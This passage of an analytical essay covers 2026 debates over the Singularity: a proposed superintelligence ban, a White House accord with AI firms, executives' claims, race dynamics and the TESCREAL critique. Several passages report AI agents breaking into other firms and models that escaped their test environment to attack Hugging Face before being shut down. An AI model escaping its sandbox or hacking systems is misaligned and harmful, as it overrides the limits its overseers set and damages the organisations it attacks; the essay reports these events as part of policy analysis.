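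By the autumn of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had proposed a bill in Congress to ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties as severe as those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Tom's Hardware. The bill's aim closely matches that of the 2025 statement, but its sponsors may not have taken it from there.

### The White House Accord of 2026

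On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The text and the history of the name suggest that the accord was not a victory for the planners, though the title alone might give that impression.

The name came from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which he thought made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On the day he signed the accord, he ordered federal agencies to use the new term instead of "artificial intelligence".

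According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, the order applied the existing American legal definition of AI to "super intelligence". That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, which could include a program that recommends films. Officials who want to discuss AI that far exceeds the best humans now need another word for it.

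In The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called the change in wording "just marketing", and Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics, said it exaggerated what AI could currently do. Officials in 2016 had described the idea of superintelligence accurately before putting it aside, but in 2026 the president adopted the word without that meaning.

The contents of the accord owe more to AI safety research. Under the terms quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, companies would monitor their models' capabilities and "alignment", the researchers' term for whether an AI pursues the goals people intend. An internal team would check these controls, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent committee of each company's board would make sure problems were fixed. Companies would also have controls to stop their models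 from hacking into other systems.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. In the months before, agents from several AI companies had broken into other firms. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties and does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

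The Trump administration had already begun to treat advanced AI as a security matter. In the June 2026 order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House argued that advanced AI capabilities made the country stronger but also raised new national security questions. Officials can reach that conclusion from what existing models do, without any theory about an intelligence explosion.

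### Executives who say that the Singularity has begun

Several technology executives said in 2026 that the Singularity had started, but they meant different things by the term. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". Musk repeated the claim in July, in reply to a post about recent advances and the break-in at Hugging Face. He did not define "singularity" either time.

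Sam Altman agreed that month, saying in a podcast interview that "this is the moment" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He had explained what he meant in a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", which described a gradual change in which each new ability soon becomes routine. This resembles the soft takeoff that Vinge discussed in 2005. Altman's version is hard to disprove, because people can count every improvement as a sign of it and an ordinary day is no evidence against it.

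In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the Singularity on 1 January. They admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", but offered economic evidence for the claim. Kahn reports that the number of companies formed through Stripe's incorporation service had more than doubled since January, and that new sign-ups to Stripe had risen by 50% in a year. The typical new customer was also earning 50% more than the previous year's new customers had at the same stage.

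A simpler explanation for these large changes is that AI tools let one person do work that used to require employees, so more people start businesses alone. An analysis of American census data found that the number of one-person firms had risen by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger companies had stayed roughly flat. Cheap and useful software could eventually transform the economy in this way without an intelligence greater than ours.

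Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most specific claim. He told hundreds of government and finance officials at the IMF and World Bank meetings in October that there was now convincing evidence that the Singularity had begun. By this he meant a loop in which AI speeds up science and the resulting discoveries help to build better AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). He also quoted Vinge's definition, which links the lecture directly to an essay from a 1993 symposium.

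Clark illustrated the claim with an extreme scenario in which the American economy grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That 43% increase would average about 9.4% a year if it took four years, several times the usual rate. At that pace the economy would still take almost eight years to double, compared with about two weeks in the next great jump Hanson described. The forecast also depends on AI continuing to improve, as Clark acknowledged in *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), from the news agency Report.

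Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Singularity had not arrived. He thought it would involve people losing control of an AI that set its own goals and could keep itself running. The models that attacked Hugging Face had escaped their test environment, but they were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

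Jackson's answer works well against anyone who treats the break-in as proof. It works less well against Clark, who uses a different test. His loop could speed up science while people stayed in control and chose all the goals. All the executives also stand to gain from the announcement, since they sell AI or services to companies that use it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Clark gave his lecture.

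### Did belief in the Singularity start a race?

Fisher and Severini make the strongest case that the old ideas still influence current policy. They call people who think AI will inevitably transform society "transformationalists", and argue that this confidence rests on three beliefs that no experiment can settle: that machines can be intelligent in the way people are, that very long historical trends are a good guide to the future, and that innovation will overcome obstacles faster than new ones appear.

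They find the same pattern in leaders of AI companies. Altman, for example, has written of "Moore's Law for everything". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, tries to distance himself from the Singularity movement but still describes technology as an almost unstoppable wave. One of their precedents is the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal production before the First World War and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

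The claim about forecasts has some support. Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, has said he formed his view of when AGI would arrive after reading a book by Kurzweil in about 2001. Broader samples have also given later dates. Müller and Bostrom's respondents together gave a 50% chance by 2040, while the machine-learning researchers Grace surveyed three years later gave 2061. Some of that difference comes from the questions, because Grace's required machines to beat people at every task.

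But a forecast can be good even if the idea behind it has a strange origin. METR's time horizons measure what AI systems have done, and anyone who distrusts Kurzweil can check them. Fisher and Severini's objection applies when a forecaster extends the trend another five years.

They also claim that belief in AGI can help bring it about. Vinge had argued in 1993 that competition would make superhuman AI impossible to stop. Suppose two companies can each work quickly or carefully, and each has an even chance of winning if both hurry. If they believe the winner will get a prize worth 100 and the loser nothing, each can expect 50 on average from hurrying. A company that works carefully while its rival hurries can expect nothing, which is 50 less. If they instead believe the winner will get 60 and the runner-up 40, hurrying is still worth 50 on average, but working carefully is worth only 10 less.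 Believing that the winner takes everything therefore gives each company a stronger reason to hurry, even if the technology is the same.

Altman used this reasoning in May 2015, when he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but Thiel's investment in DeepMind supports the claim about funding.

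The case is weaker for governments, because countries have competed over aircraft, rockets and computer chips without believing in the Singularity. In late 2024 a congressional commission did recommend a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and Trump said at the signing of the accord that "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." But belief in the Singularity can also lead people to want a halt, as it has at MIRI. It encourages racing mainly when people also believe that the winner will keep a lasting advantage and that nobody can stop the other competitors.

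### The ideological critique

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics research, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the ideas themselves. In a 2024 article they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe, and longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

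Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a belief that humanity should be replaced or greatly enhanced. They trace this belief to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also argue that people who want to create superior minds and people who warn about such minds both draw money and attention towards AGI, while the companies developing it exploit low-paid workers, build biased systems and concentrate power.

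They also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a product against a description of what it is for, such as the maximum load of a bridge or the diseases a medical scanner should detect. Nobody can write such a description for a system that is supposed to do everything, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes. Karnofsky's case for tools is similar, though he was concerned about a catastrophe that they consider a distraction.

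Their evidence for shared membership is good, and several people in the earlier sections belonged to more than one of these movements. But the acronym groups together people who seriously disagree. Extropians argued over whether the Singularity would happen, and MIRI now wants governments to stop the companies that other members of the supposed bundle run. Huxley's views do not show what a MIRI researcher believes today. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not support the idea that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms, although such talk may still affect which research donors fund.

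### Measured progress and the incidents of 2026

A simpler explanation for most of the change in expectations is that AI improved and people noticed, and this fits the timing better. The Summits took place from 2006 to 2012, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and the Puerto Rico conference was in 2015. If arguments were enough, researchers' forecasts should have shifted in the following years, but Grace's combined forecast moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved by 13 years in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

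Watching AI do particular things can explain at most part of that jump. In both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as writing a bestselling novel. On average, the 2023 dates were only about one year earlier. Researchers had changed their general view of where AI was heading much more than their view of individual tasks. The public warnings of 2023 may have contributed, or the chatbots may have convinced researchers that one system could learn many tasks at once.

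Progress in AI also does not easily explain the founding and early funding of the companies. When Thiel backed DeepMind, and even when Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI, no AI could hold a sensible conversation on an unfamiliar subject. The founders and early investors acted on a belief about the future, and some of them had met through the Singularity Summit or read the same books. The forums probably did make a difference here, though a rival laboratory might have made similar progress a few years later. Gebru and Torres's account of ideology likewise explains the early money better than the much larger sums that followed once the products had customers.

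The incidents of 2026 seem to have mattered more to governments than any scenario. Officials had read warnings about uncontrolled AI for years, but the accord and its commitment on hacking came only after real break-ins. Washington has still not imposed binding rules on the companies. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2026), Trump answered calls for regulation that September by saying the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. Vance, who had read *AI 2027* the year before, called the companies' own requests for regulation a Trojan horse.
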